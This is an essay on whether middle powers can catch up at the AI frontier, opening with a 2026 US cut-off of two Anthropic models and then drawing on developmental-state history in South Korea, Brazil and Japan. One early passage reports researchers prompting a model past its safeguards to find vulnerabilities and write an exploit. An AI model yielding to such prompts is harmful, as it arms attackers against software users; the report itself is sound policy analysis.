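# Can middle powers catch up at the AI frontier, and what happens to safety commitments if they try?

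## Why middle powers want their own frontier AI, and what a developmental state is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best available at the time. Firms in the United States and China build nearly all of them. A middle power is any other state or bloc with the money, firms or market to influence AI, such as South Korea, France, Japan, India, Canada, the Gulf monarchies or the European Union. Several of these now pay for what they call sovereign AI, meaning AI models or computing capacity that a state controls, or can keep using if foreign suppliers cut it off. Some are trying to build frontier models. Closing the gap in capability with an industry's leaders is called catch-up, and governments have tried it before in steel, ships, computers, chips and aircraft. A few of these efforts produced world-leading industries, while others cost a lot and achieved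 little.

Until 2026 the case for sovereign AI rested mostly on what a foreign government might do. In June the US government did it.

### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

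Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained in the letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. The order was triggered by a narrower finding from Amazon researchers, who had used prompts to get around Fable 5's safeguards and have the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter contained no specifics and that other public models could find the same flaws. It later reported that every model it tried, down to its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, but more than 80 cybersecurity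 executives and experts signed a letter supporting it.

The legal instrument matters to anyone outside the United States. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The department used an "is informed" letter, which, as an essay for the Harvard Law Review explains, lets officials tell a single company, confidentially and in writing, that it now needs a licence. Export lawyers doubted that the rules cover a model that customers use remotely and never receive, and the question was still unsettled when the order ended. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access with no warning and no remedy under their contracts.

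On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, although Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international Glasswing partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, and that Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls.

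Over the same period, OpenAI received a request that it thought unwise to refuse, rather than an order backed by criminal penalties like Anthropic's. On 26 June the company announced its GPT-5.6 models but, at the government's request, opened them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. General release followed on 9 July, after testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some later accounts describe Washington as "barring" the release, but in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) a White House official insisted that no permission was necessary and that the timing was up to the company.

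Foreign governments reacted within days. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on 14 June that "it is never a good idea to have one option", according to Fortune's *Canadian PM warns US restrictions on Anthropic show danger* (2026). The order also halted the South Korean government's and companies' participation in Glasswing, according to Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*. Four days later the country's deputy prime minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in Seoul that its own technology mattered more than ever, Bloomingbit reported. The French AI and Digital Council, in *Dependence Day* (2026), saw the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reported that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI with electricity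 and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Nolan also reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

On the whole, these governments did not turn away from Washington. At a closed G7 lunch that same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules. The lunch produced nothing binding, but *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada supported the proposal, days after Carney's warning. Later in June, the EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, after France dropped its objections.

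Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, but Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available throughout. Foreign users lost the margin between the best model and the next best, which a national model that trails the frontier would not have restored. Such a model would have protected them against a wider cut-off, which has not happened. Researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagreed about whether Europe should build its own models. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin concluded that Europe must develop and run capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build anything to rival Mythos and should secure access by contract, using data centre investment and trade threats as leverage.

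### Who builds frontier models, and who pays to join them

American companies make the most capable models, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with SpaceXAI some way behind in most rankings. Chinese firms come next, and several publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to the research group Epoch AI, the United States and China hold about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity. The United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight, according to South Korean science ministry figures based on Epoch's list and cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). South Korea's eight are a good result for the money, though none matched the leading models.

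A government that fears an American cut-off can download a Chinese open-weight model at almost no cost, and nobody can then switch it off. Brookings concludes that this weakens the commercial reason for building another general-purpose model. But Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that commercial companies may stop releasing their weights, and a downloaded model quickly becomes outdated without a successor.

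The table lists the main national programmes. The EU sums and the Japanese chip count come from Brookings, and the Mistral fundraising figure comes from Nolan. The other entries come from announcements by governments and their suppliers between 2024 and early 2026. Announced money is often not yet spent, and some of these sums pay for models while others pay for buildings and chips, so adding up the column would not give a meaningful total.

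| Middle power | Main effort | Money | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | State-backed model project with competing consortia | About ₩530 billion (2025) | Up to 50,000 Nvidia GPUs for public use |
| France | Mistral, a private developer with state backing | In talks in June 2026 to raise $3.5 billion | 18,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell systems in a first phase |
| European Union | Up to seven "gigafactories" (large computing centres) | Up to €10 billion public; at least €20 billion private sought | About 100,000 advanced chips per site |
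| United Arab Emirates | Abu Dhabi computing campus; state-funded models | No published total | US approval in 2025 for up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s or equivalent |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, owned by the sovereign wealth fund | Up to $10 billion over five years, jointly with the chipmaker AMD | US approval in 2025 on the same terms |
| Japan | Noetra, models for robots and industry | About ¥387 billion in the industry ministry's 2026 budget for models, data and robotics | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs |
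| India | IndiaAI Mission | ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years | More than 38,000 GPUs at subsidised prices |
| Canada | Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | Up to C$2 billion | No published target |

Five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) expect to spend a combined total of more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. No programme in the table comes within a tenth of that. Nearly all the chips listed are also American. Brookings notes that Noetra's cluster will remain exposed to US jurisdiction, and the Gulf states could not take delivery of their chips until Washington approved. A programme meant to protect a country from being cut off by the US can therefore still leave it dependent on American chips.

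### The developmental state

Governments trying to catch up with less money than the leaders and with borrowed technology can copy a well-studied model, the developmental state, in which a skilled bureaucracy steers credit and protection to chosen industries. The idea comes from the American political scientist Chalmers Johnson, whose *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982) traced Japanese industrial policy from 1925 to 1975 through the Ministry of International Trade and Industry. Johnson argued that American officials set the rules of competition without a view about which industries the country ought to have, while Japanese officials had such a view and acted on it. In the 1950s the ministry decided which firms could buy foreign currency to import machinery and technology, and it could also steer cheap loans and tax relief to them. The firms remained private and competed for customers.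 Johnson thought this was essential because the ministry's methods worked by using the market.

Johnson had less to say about why the favoured firms did not simply pocket the help. The economist Alice Amsden took up that question in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), a study of South Korea. Korean firms in the 1960s had no inventions of their own and industrialised by what Amsden called learning, which meant buying, copying and improving technology that others already had. Low wages alone did not let them beat Japanese competitors, so they needed subsidies. Firms in dozens of other poor countries needed them too, and many of those countries subsidised just as freely. Amsden argued that the Korean government differed by demanding performance in return. It had taken control of the commercial banks in 1961, so it could give more credit to firms that met its targets and deny it to those that missed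 them.

Robert Wade's *Governing the Market* (1990), a study of Taiwan, distinguishes between a government that leads the market, by getting firms to make investments they would otherwise have avoided, and one that follows it, by paying for investments firms would have made anyway. A ministry's annual report would not show the difference. Wade found enough leading in Taiwan to credit the government with part of Taiwan's economic growth, alongside high investment and exposure to foreign competition. The same test applies to AI, where a government that buys chips for a company investors were about to fund has changed very little.

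The sociologist Peter Evans asked what sort of officials could do any of this. To choose sensibly, they need detailed knowledge of an industry, which requires constant contact with its managers. But officials that close to firms tend to end up serving those firms' interests. In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), Evans argued that the successful states combined embeddedness, meaning dense ties to business, with autonomy, meaning a civil service that recruited on merit and offered careers good enough that officials did not need favours from the firms they supervised.

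Suppose banks in a country charge 15% interest. The government lends a shipyard $100 million at 5%, a subsidy worth $10 million a year, and keeps foreign ships out of the home market. In exchange, the yard must sell a fifth of its output abroad by the third year and half by the sixth. If it fails, its interest rate rises to 15% and the next loan goes to a rival. This is a state-firm bargain, which covers what a state gives a firm (here credit and protection, in AI more often chips) and what the state can demand or withdraw in return. The export requirement is a form of export discipline, which makes state support depend on sales abroad.

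Exports are a good test of a shipyard because they are hard to fake. Local shipowners have to buy from the yard whatever its ships are like, and the officials who chose it would like to report a success. A Norwegian shipowner has no reason to favor it. The yard can still inflate its exports somewhat by selling abroad at a loss and recovering the money from its captive customers at home, so a careful ministry also looks at prices. The larger weakness is that a threat to withdraw support isn't credible if the country has only one yard, because everyone knows that the government will not let it close.

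Both points apply to AI. A model developer that sells to its own country's ministries has no foreign customer like the Norwegian shipowner. One that sells abroad faces unusually tough competition, because its buyers can use a Chinese open-weight model and pay only to run it. Much of the European reaction in June centred on a single company, Mistral, and governments that backed only Mistral would have very little to threaten it with.

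### Objections to the theory

Some economists doubt that the ministries did much at all. Growth accounting splits an economy's growth into the part that comes from more capital, the part from more and better-schooled workers, and whatever remains, which economists call total factor productivity:

growth of output = (capital's share × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour) + growth of productivity

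Alwyn Young's *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995) measured how much of East Asia's growth came from productivity. South Korea's output outside farming grew by 10.3% a year between 1966 and 1990, and productivity accounted for only 1.7 points of that. In Singapore it accounted for almost nothing. On these figures, growth came mostly from heavy investment, along with more people in work and more schooling. Dani Rodrik replied in *Getting Interventions Right* (1995) that the South Korean and Taiwanese governments brought the investment about by coordinating and subsidising projects that no firm would have risked alone, in countries whose workers already had unusually good schooling for their incomes. I find the two accounts compatible, since Young's figures do not explain why investment was so high. But they do suggest that the state may have been good at gathering resources without making firms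 unusually efficient, which matters for a middle power that hopes to make up for a small budget with cleverness.

Japan, Johnson's own case, poses a different problem for the idea of a developmental state. Richard Beason and David Weinstein compared government support across Japanese industries from 1955 to 1990 and found that a disproportionate share went to slow-growing ones, with no sign that it raised their productivity.

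The case for developmental states also has a selection problem. Amsden and Wade studied South Korea and Taiwan because those countries had grown. Argentina, Turkey and India also gave firms cheap credit and tariff protection, but their results have drawn less praise. Defenders answer that these states lacked discipline, which may be true, but the answer is circular if the only evidence of discipline is that the industry succeeded. To test it, someone would have to find a case in which a government cut off a favoured firm before anyone knew whether the industry would succeed. Evans handled selection better than most by comparing South Korea with Brazil and India.

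Finally, the conditions that helped South Korea and Taiwan may not return. The United States gave them aid, bought their exports and tolerated their protected home markets because it wanted strong allies against communism. Park Chung-hee, who took power in South Korea in a coup in 1961, could threaten businessmen with prison, and Taiwan lived under martial law until 1987. Few of today's middle powers could govern that way or would want to. The Gulf monarchies are the obvious exception, and Japan shows that elections and industrial policy can coexist. Since 1995, the World Trade Organization's subsidy agreement has also prohibited most members from tying subsidies to exports, the plainest form of export discipline. But the agreement covers goods, and access to an AI model is a service, so governments may be freer to use this method for AI than for shipbuilding.

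The biggest change is that the leader now moves faster and is less willing to sell. Steel and ship technology moved slowly, and firms that had it would license it or sell the machines. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of two to three and a half every year, and the leading country has now shown that it will withhold the product.

### What to compare

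The middle powers' efforts raise two questions. Can a state that starts this far behind reach the frontier, or get close enough that the gap does not matter? And what happens to its safety commitments while it tries? A safety commitment is a law, official pledge or company promise to test AI models, limit their risks or report on them. The second question arose within days of the June order, when Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, responded by criticising Britain for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI capacity. This is catch-up pressure, the argument that a rule must be weakened, delayed or left unenforced because the country is behind. Yet Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so a country with no frontier developer of its own already had some part in checking the model.

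Older industries offer evidence on both questions, and so do the AI programmes now under way. Four things are worth looking for in each:

- Speed: how many years passed between the first serious state money and a product that foreigners bought on its merits, and whether the leaders had moved on by then.
- Discipline: what test the state set, and whether it ever withdrew support from a firm that failed it.
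- Bargain: what the state gave, and what it could still take back once the firm had grown large.
- Safety rules: whether the government weakened, postponed or stopped enforcing them, whether it gave being behind as the reason, and what, if anything, made it change course.

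## Export targets and state credit: South Korea's heavy industry and Brazil's computers

In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would expect its Asian allies to provide the soldiers for their own defence. By early 1971 he had withdrawn about 20,000 troops from South Korea, a third of the American force there. North Korea was spending roughly twice as much as the South on its armed forces, and South Korean factories could not yet make modern weapons. In January 1973 President Park Chung-hee announced a heavy and chemical industry drive. Like the governments that reacted to the June 2026 order, he wanted his country to make something it had relied on Washington to provide.

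The drive covered steel, non-ferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Arms makers would need these materials and parts, and Japan had recently succeeded with much the same list. Officials wanted heavy industry to supply half of exports by 1980, and they allowed about ten years for a new industry to go from heavy state support to world standard. In 1969 the US Export-Import Bank and the World Bank had blocked a proposed steel mill. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) recounts that the World Bank thought South Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel".

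### What the state gave and what it asked for

Park's government controlled the banks. About half of all domestic credit was policy loans, which banks made on the government's instructions at interest rates averaging five percentage points below the benchmark. Inflation often exceeded those rates, so a favoured firm could repay less in real terms than it had borrowed.

The government also decided which firms could borrow abroad and guaranteed their loans. Choi and Levchenko (2021), in *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*, collected the loan contracts from the national archives. Between 1973 and 1979, manufacturers signed 369 contracts worth $18.7 billion in 2015 dollars, or 17% of South Korea's GDP in 1972. The average interest rate was 9%, or about 1% after adjusting for American inflation, while informal lenders in South Korea charged 30% to 40%. Only about 9% of the firms in the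 data received such a loan.

According to Westphal (1990) in *Industrial Policy in an Export-Propelled Economy*, protection from imports helped new industries even more than cheap credit did. The government typically gave a new industry's first large plant a temporary monopoly and used import quotas to guarantee it profitable sales at home. It is less clear how much the drive itself raised protection. Lane found in *Online Appendix for Manufacturing Revolutions* that tariffs and quotas were lower on the targeted goods than on other manufactured goods. In steel, though, the share of imports under restriction rose from 28% in 1968 to 75% in 1978.

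The government used export targets, a system that predated the drive, to keep protected firms from becoming complacent. From 1965 Park chaired a monthly meeting of ministers, bank chiefs and leading exporters. Officials set each year's national target by adding up firms' own forecasts, according to K-Developedia, an online archive of South Korea's development. They then set quarterly targets for individual firms, products and markets. Staff in an "export situation room" next to the minister's office watched for shortfalls and spoke to the big exporters almost every day. If customs officers held up a shipment of parts, the minister sometimes intervened.

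Exporters received most of the benefits automatically. Between 1966 and 1972, banks lent to them at up to 17 percentage points below ordinary rates, and firms that supplied them with parts also qualified. Exporters could import machines and materials duty-free. The best performers also received national awards, better access to credit and more lenient treatment from the tax office.

New industries also had to sell a fast-rising share of their output at world prices while their subsidies shrank. Suppose a carmaker spends $3,000 on each additional car. Protected by an import quota, it sells 10,000 a year at home for $5,000 each, but it can get only $2,500 abroad. Its home sales earn $20 million above those costs, so it can easily afford the $1 million it loses by exporting 2,000 cars. If the target rises to 30,000 cars, it loses $15 million, which is most of its profit at home. If it cuts its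 cost per car to $2,400, the same exports earn $3 million. Protection therefore gave the firm money to spend on learning, while the rising target increased its losses if it failed to cut costs.

Firms that missed their export targets usually faced milder consequences than the system's reputation suggests. The National's *Hands-on approach that quickly took Korea from poverty to prosperity* describes Park asking a silent room why a target had not been met. But officials negotiated the targets with the firms and sometimes added an incentive to get them accepted, and firms often exceeded them. Westphal describes the penalty as indirect, since a firm that made no effort had reason to expect trouble elsewhere in its business and sometimes got it.

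Occasionally the state went much further. Shinjin had been the country's biggest carmaker in the 1960s, but when it got into difficulties in the 1970s, the state development bank took over its half of a joint venture with General Motors and later passed that stake to the Daewoo group. This kind of power could also be abused. In 1985 the banks cut off credit to Kukje, one of the largest conglomerates, and it collapsed. Its founder blamed his failure to donate enough to the causes of Park's successor, Chun Doo-hwan, and in 1993 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government had acted unconstitutionally.

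### Steel and cars

The government founded Pohang Iron and Steel, or POSCO, in 1968. After the lenders refused, it paid for much of the first mill with money that Japan had agreed to provide in a 1965 settlement of colonial-era claims. Japanese steelmakers supplied the technology and trained the staff. The mill produced its first steel in 1973. Amsden reports that by 1981 the World Bank, which had rejected the earlier project, rated POSCO among the most efficient steelmakers in the world. In 1986 US Steel made it an equal partner in a California mill that finished steel shipped from South Korea. POSCO took five years to start producing and about 13 to match the best. It also entered an industry where the leading firms were willing to sell what they knew.

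Hyundai Motor took longer. It opened in December 1967, assembled Fords, and launched its own car, the Pony, at the end of 1975 with a Mitsubishi engine and Italian styling. It exported the first few to Ecuador in 1976, but for years it sold Ponys abroad for less than they cost to make and made up the losses at home. Cherif, Hasanov and Xie (2026), in *Building on a swamp*, argue that car policy in the 1970s served the home market because Park overruled economic planners who wanted internationally competitive firms. Carmakers' profit rates were 30% below the manufacturing average, and the planners complained of high prices and low quality in a 1980 report. When oil prices jumped, Hyundai, Daewoo and Kia all faced bankruptcy.

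The government then changed the terms. In 1981 it forced Kia out of passenger cars because it thought the market too small for three producers. From 1982 carmakers had to report export targets, and officials rewarded or punished them on the results. Cherif and colleagues give these figures for the whole industry:

| Year | Cars produced | Cars exported | Share exported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 133,084 | 26,283 | 20% |
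| 1983 | 221,019 | 24,510 | 11% |
| 1985 | 378,361 | 123,110 | 33% |
| 1986 | 601,546 | 306,369 | 51% |
| 1988 | 1,083,655 | 576,134 | 53% |

Hyundai entered Canada in 1984 and the United States in 1986, 18 years after it opened. In its second year in the United States, its sales rose 56% while the overall market shrank 10%.

Cars are useful evidence because the country and the main firms stayed the same while the test changed, but other things changed too. In 1981 Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States, and Japanese makers moved to more expensive models, leaving the cheapest part of the market open. Hyundai had also had more than a decade of practice in a protected market by then, and nobody can say how it would have done without it.

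Kia's removal partly answers the complaint that defenders of these states recognise discipline only in industries that later succeeded. In 1981 the industry was exporting about 26,000 cars a year and was close to failure, so nobody could yet know how it would turn out when the government pushed out Kia, a favoured firm. But the government did so to give the other two firms enough sales, not because of Kia's export record.

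### What the drive achieved

Two successful companies could have been lucky, so economists have tried to measure the drive as a whole. Lane compared industries named in the drive's laws with other manufacturing industries between 1967 and 1986, using a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in targeted industries) − (change in untargeted industries)

This comparison gives the right answer only if the two groups' output would have moved in parallel without the policy, as it did before 1973. The lenders' refusals also suggest that outsiders did not expect the targeted group to take off by itself, although officials may still have picked industries that were about to do well.

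After 1973, output in the targeted industries was on average 128% higher than if they had grown only as fast as the others. The estimate is about 77% with coarser industry data, which go back further. Output per worker was 17% higher and prices were about 10% lower. Targeted products were also 10.6 percentage points more likely to reach comparative advantage, meaning they made up a larger share of South Korea's exports than of the world's. The export gains kept growing after the drive ended in 1979, so an evaluation that year would have missed much of the benefit. Industries that bought a lot from the targeted ones also grew faster, and Lane found no sign that other manufacturers had invested less.

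These industries grew much more in size than in efficiency. In the 1980s their plants were between 0% and 6% more productive than others, after Lane adjusted for capital and labour. Young found the same pattern for the whole economy, as the previous section described. Lane did not count what the policy cost, so a 128% rise in output could still have been a bad use of money.

Choi and Levchenko did estimate the costs, following individual firms for 30 years. Officials may have lent to firms that would have grown anyway, so the researchers used the fact that the drive had concentrated on nine areas in the south-east, far from the North Korean border. They compared the gap between heavy-industry firms and others inside those areas with the same gap elsewhere. They found that doubling a firm's subsidised credit added 8.3 percentage points to its total sales growth between about 1982 and 2009,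 or 0.3 points a year. The statistical link between location and credit is rather weak after allowing for the influence of neighbouring firms, but tests designed for weak links still point to a positive effect.

They then built a model of the economy and ran it without the drive. South Koreans would have been 3% to 4% worse off, after counting the losses of firms that received nothing. Between 60% and 75% of the drive's benefit comes from firms becoming more productive by producing more, so the result depends heavily on how the model treats learning. The drive helped, but the economy was growing by about 10% a year, so most of that growth must have come from other sources.

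Other researchers are less positive. The Korea Economic Institute's *Industrial Policy* reports that output and labour productivity grew faster in the targeted industries and regions, but that misallocation across firms within those industries got worse, with too much capital and labour in firms that used them poorly.

### Debt, idle plants and the crisis of 1980

South Korea's foreign debt rose from $4 billion in 1973 to $15 billion in 1978 and $47 billion in 1985. Light industries such as textiles still earned most of the country's export income, but their share of credit fell from 66% in 1973–74 to 40% over the next five years. Meanwhile, rival conglomerates built plants to make the same heavy machinery, and much of the capacity stood idle.

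Economic officials had begun to cut back the heavy-industry drive in the spring of 1979, before the head of Park's intelligence service shot him dead that October. In 1980 the economy shrank and inflation reached about 30%. The drive, the second oil shock, a bad harvest and political turmoil all contributed, and no one has convincingly separated their effects. The new military government ended the special interest rates and made each conglomerate choose a heavy industry to specialise in. It also nationalised a large power-equipment works at Changwon that its owners could not sustain. Heavy industry reached half of manufactured exports in 1983, three years after the target date.

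The new plants also harmed people living nearby. South Korea had had a pollution law since 1963, but officials did little to enforce it while the industrial complexes were being built. In the early 1980s, villagers beside the metal smelters at Onsan fell ill in large numbers. The government denied that pollution was the cause and later moved the residents away.

### Brazil's reserved market

Brazil's military government also worried about depending on American technology. In the early 1970s IBM and Burroughs supplied most of the country's computers. From 1976 officials used their control of import licences to reserve the market for minicomputers, the mid-sized machines of the day, for Brazilian-owned firms, and they later extended the rule to microcomputers. In October 1984 Congress wrote the policy into law for eight years. Foreign companies could keep making mainframes in Brazil but could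 not sell small computers there, even ones built locally.

To qualify, a firm had to be Brazilian-owned and use a growing share of Brazilian parts. It did not have to export or match a foreign price. Dozens of firms entered and competed with each other, mostly making copies of Apple, Tandy and IBM machines. Brazil therefore had more domestic competition in computers than South Korea had in cars, but it lacked foreign customers.

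The economists Eduardo Luzio and Shane Greenstein measured the results in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (1995) by comparing prices for the same computer performance in Brazil and abroad. Computers change too fast for list prices to be compared directly, so they used hedonic regression, which estimates how much buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or processor speed. Brazilian prices for a given performance fell quickly through the 1980s, so local firms were learning. But foreign prices also fell quickly, and equivalent computers remained more expensive in Brazil throughout the period.

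A price gap of this kind can also be expressed in years. Suppose foreign prices for a given performance fall by a quarter each year, and the local machine costs twice as much as the foreign one. The local industry is then about 2.4 years behind, because prices falling at that rate take that long to halve. If local prices fall at the same rate, the industry will still be 2.4 years behind a decade later, even though its machines will have improved greatly. A protected AI developer could likewise make each model far better than its last without getting any closer to the frontier.

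Because of the lag, banks, factories and universities bought older and more expensive machines than their foreign competitors, and many people bought smuggled ones. The policy also brought Brazil into conflict with the United States. President Ronald Reagan ordered a trade investigation in 1985 and threatened tariffs in 1987, after Brazil refused to license Microsoft's operating system because a local firm made a similar one. President Fernando Collor, who took office in 1990, began to open the market, and the reservation ended in October 1992. Most of the local manufacturers then closed or became partners of foreign brands, but Brazil kept a generation of trained engineers and a strong business in bank automation.

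### Would a foreign test have saved Brazil's computers?

Both governments shut out imports and had national security in mind. South Korean firms had to satisfy foreign buyers to receive government support, but Brazilian computer firms did not. This may not explain why the results differed, because the countries also differed in many other ways.

Brazil had far more people than South Korea, so its firms could rely on the home market, while South Korean firms soon outgrew theirs. Brazil's debt crisis began in 1982, and very high inflation followed. Brazil returned to civilian rule in 1985, and its computer makers could lobby Congress in a way that nobody could lobby Park. South Korea also faced a military threat that kept its officials focused. Westphal, who thinks export targets worked, gives most weight to politics. He believes selective industrial policy has mostly held back development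 elsewhere in the third world, and he is very sceptical that other governments could copy South Korea's without drastic political change.

Lee (2024), in *Innovation–Development Detour in South Korea*, rejects one version of this objection, that South Korea simply started with advantages. Its income per person in 1960 was a tenth of the American level and lower than Thailand's. War had destroyed most of its infrastructure, and it needed American food aid into the 1970s. Lee also points out that only about 47% of children were enrolled in primary school under Japanese rule. That last point is weaker than it looks, because enrolment rose quickly after independence and was nearly universal by about 1960, and South Korea's young workers could read when Park took power.

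Comparisons are more informative when they hold more things constant. South Korean cars did badly in the 1970s without a serious export test and well in the 1980s with one. Brazil succeeded with Embraer, a state-owned aircraft maker founded in 1969 whose home market was too small to sustain it. Embraer sold its first planes abroad in 1975, and American regional airlines were flying them within a few years. Like Brazil, South Korea restricted imports of small computers in the 1980s, yet by 1985 Daewoo was building the Leading Edge Model D, a popular low-priced IBM-compatible, for the American market.

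These examples make it hard to blame Brazil's result on the country or the product alone, but they do not prove that an export rule would have rescued its computer makers. Embraer exported because it had to, and it also had unusually good engineers from a well-funded air force institute. Many of the Brazilian computer firms would probably have gone bankrupt if they had been forced to sell abroad in 1985. Even that would have been useful to the government, which would have learned seven years earlier that they were not catching up.

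The hardest difference to dismiss is how fast the technology changes. A steel mill five years out of date in 1975 could still make a profit, while a computer five years out of date was close to worthless. Most of South Korea's successes under the drive were in slow-moving industries like steel and ships, which suited a patient, ten-year effort. But its firms later took the lead in memory chips, which also go out of date within a few years, so a fast-moving frontier does not make catching up impossible.

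## Computers and chips in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Memory chips are a closer match for AI than steel or ships because they go out of date quickly and each generation costs more to develop than the last. The main kind is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which holds the data a computer is working on. From the early 1970s, makers quadrupled the capacity of a DRAM chip roughly every three years, from 1 kilobit to 4 megabits at the end of the 1980s. A firm one generation behind was therefore about three years behind.

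*Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) describes how the lead in memory chips passed from the United States to Japan around 1980 and from Japan to South Korea in the 1990s. American companies kept their lead in microprocessors and in the design of custom chips. Memory depends more on expensive factories and less on clever design than those products do.

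### Japan's joint chip project

Japan's government had paid for computer and chip research since the early 1960s, but its firms stayed one generation behind. They were close to mastering the 1K chip when American firms launched the 4K, and close to mastering the 4K when the 16K appeared. Then IBM began planning computers that would use much denser chips, made with what engineers called very large-scale integration, or VLSI.

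In 1976 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, or MITI, brought the five main computer makers (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba) into a research association that ran until 1980. METI, the ministry that replaced MITI in 2001, puts the cost at ¥73 billion, about $300 million at the time, of which the government paid ¥29 billion. Engineers from rival firms worked in a joint laboratory on shared problems, such as drawing finer circuits with an electron beam. The firms still designed their own chips and competed to sell them.

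During these years the firms also stopped copying each American chip in turn, which had left them, like Brazil's computer makers, improving without closing the gap. They now developed the 16K and 64K chips at the same time, which took far more money, and they had a 64K chip in 1979, about when the Americans did. They also worked hard on manufacturing. When Hewlett-Packard compared 16K chips in 1980, those from the best American supplier had six times as many errors as those from the worst Japanese one, and the Japanese chips were cheaper. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan records that Japan overtook the United States in 64K chips in 1981 and had 80% of the whole DRAM market in 1987. Most American makers, including Intel, stopped making DRAM.

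Historians disagree about how much of this the project caused. Shin reports that later researchers credit it with little more than cooperation on electron-beam equipment, and that only 15% to 20% of the budget went to joint laboratories. By METI's own estimate, subsidies to the five firms and the association never exceeded 0.5% of the firms' sales between 1973 and 1984. Japanese chipmakers had other advantages. They invested 17.8% of their sales in plant and equipment between 1973 and 1978, against 12% for American firms. They belonged to large electronics companies that could support them through a slump, while American antitrust rules kept AT&T and IBM from selling chips on the open market. The ¥29 billion probably helped more by getting five rivals to aim at the same future chip than by funding their work. The firms also paid 60% of the cost themselves, which suggests they believed in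 the goal.

### The Fifth Generation

By 1979 Japanese computers were about as good as foreign ones, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted Japan to lead. It asked a committee to plan a kind of computer that nobody had built, and after more than a hundred meetings the government launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account of the project by Koichi Furukawa of Keio University. The planners wanted a prototype with about 1,000 processors working in parallel that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second.

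They were betting that a machine could become intelligent by reasoning from a large store of facts and rules. In logic programming, the programmer writes down the facts and rules, and the computer works out the answer without being given the steps. Given the facts that Aiko is Kenji's parent and Kenji is Yumi's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can work out that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent. Each use of a rule is one inference. A large problem needs millions of inferences, and many can run at once, so the planners expected special parallel hardware to be very fast.

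The best-known logic language, Prolog, tries rules one at a time and backtracks when one fails, which does not suit parallel machines. The researchers therefore wrote their own language, KL1. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) explains that languages of this type run only the first rule whose condition holds and drop the alternatives. This made parallel work manageable, but the computer no longer automatically searched through every possible answer, which had been much of Prolog's appeal.

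Japan's Fifth Generation project met its main speed target. Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993) put the measured performance at 150 million inferences per second, within the planned range. The largest machine had 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum, and the project cost about ¥54 billion over 11 years. But Feigenbaum and Shrobe found that its applications never got beyond demonstrations, and that the computer makers lost interest because customers had no use for them and the programming language Prolog was outside the mainstream. In June 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners, according to a New York Times story reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

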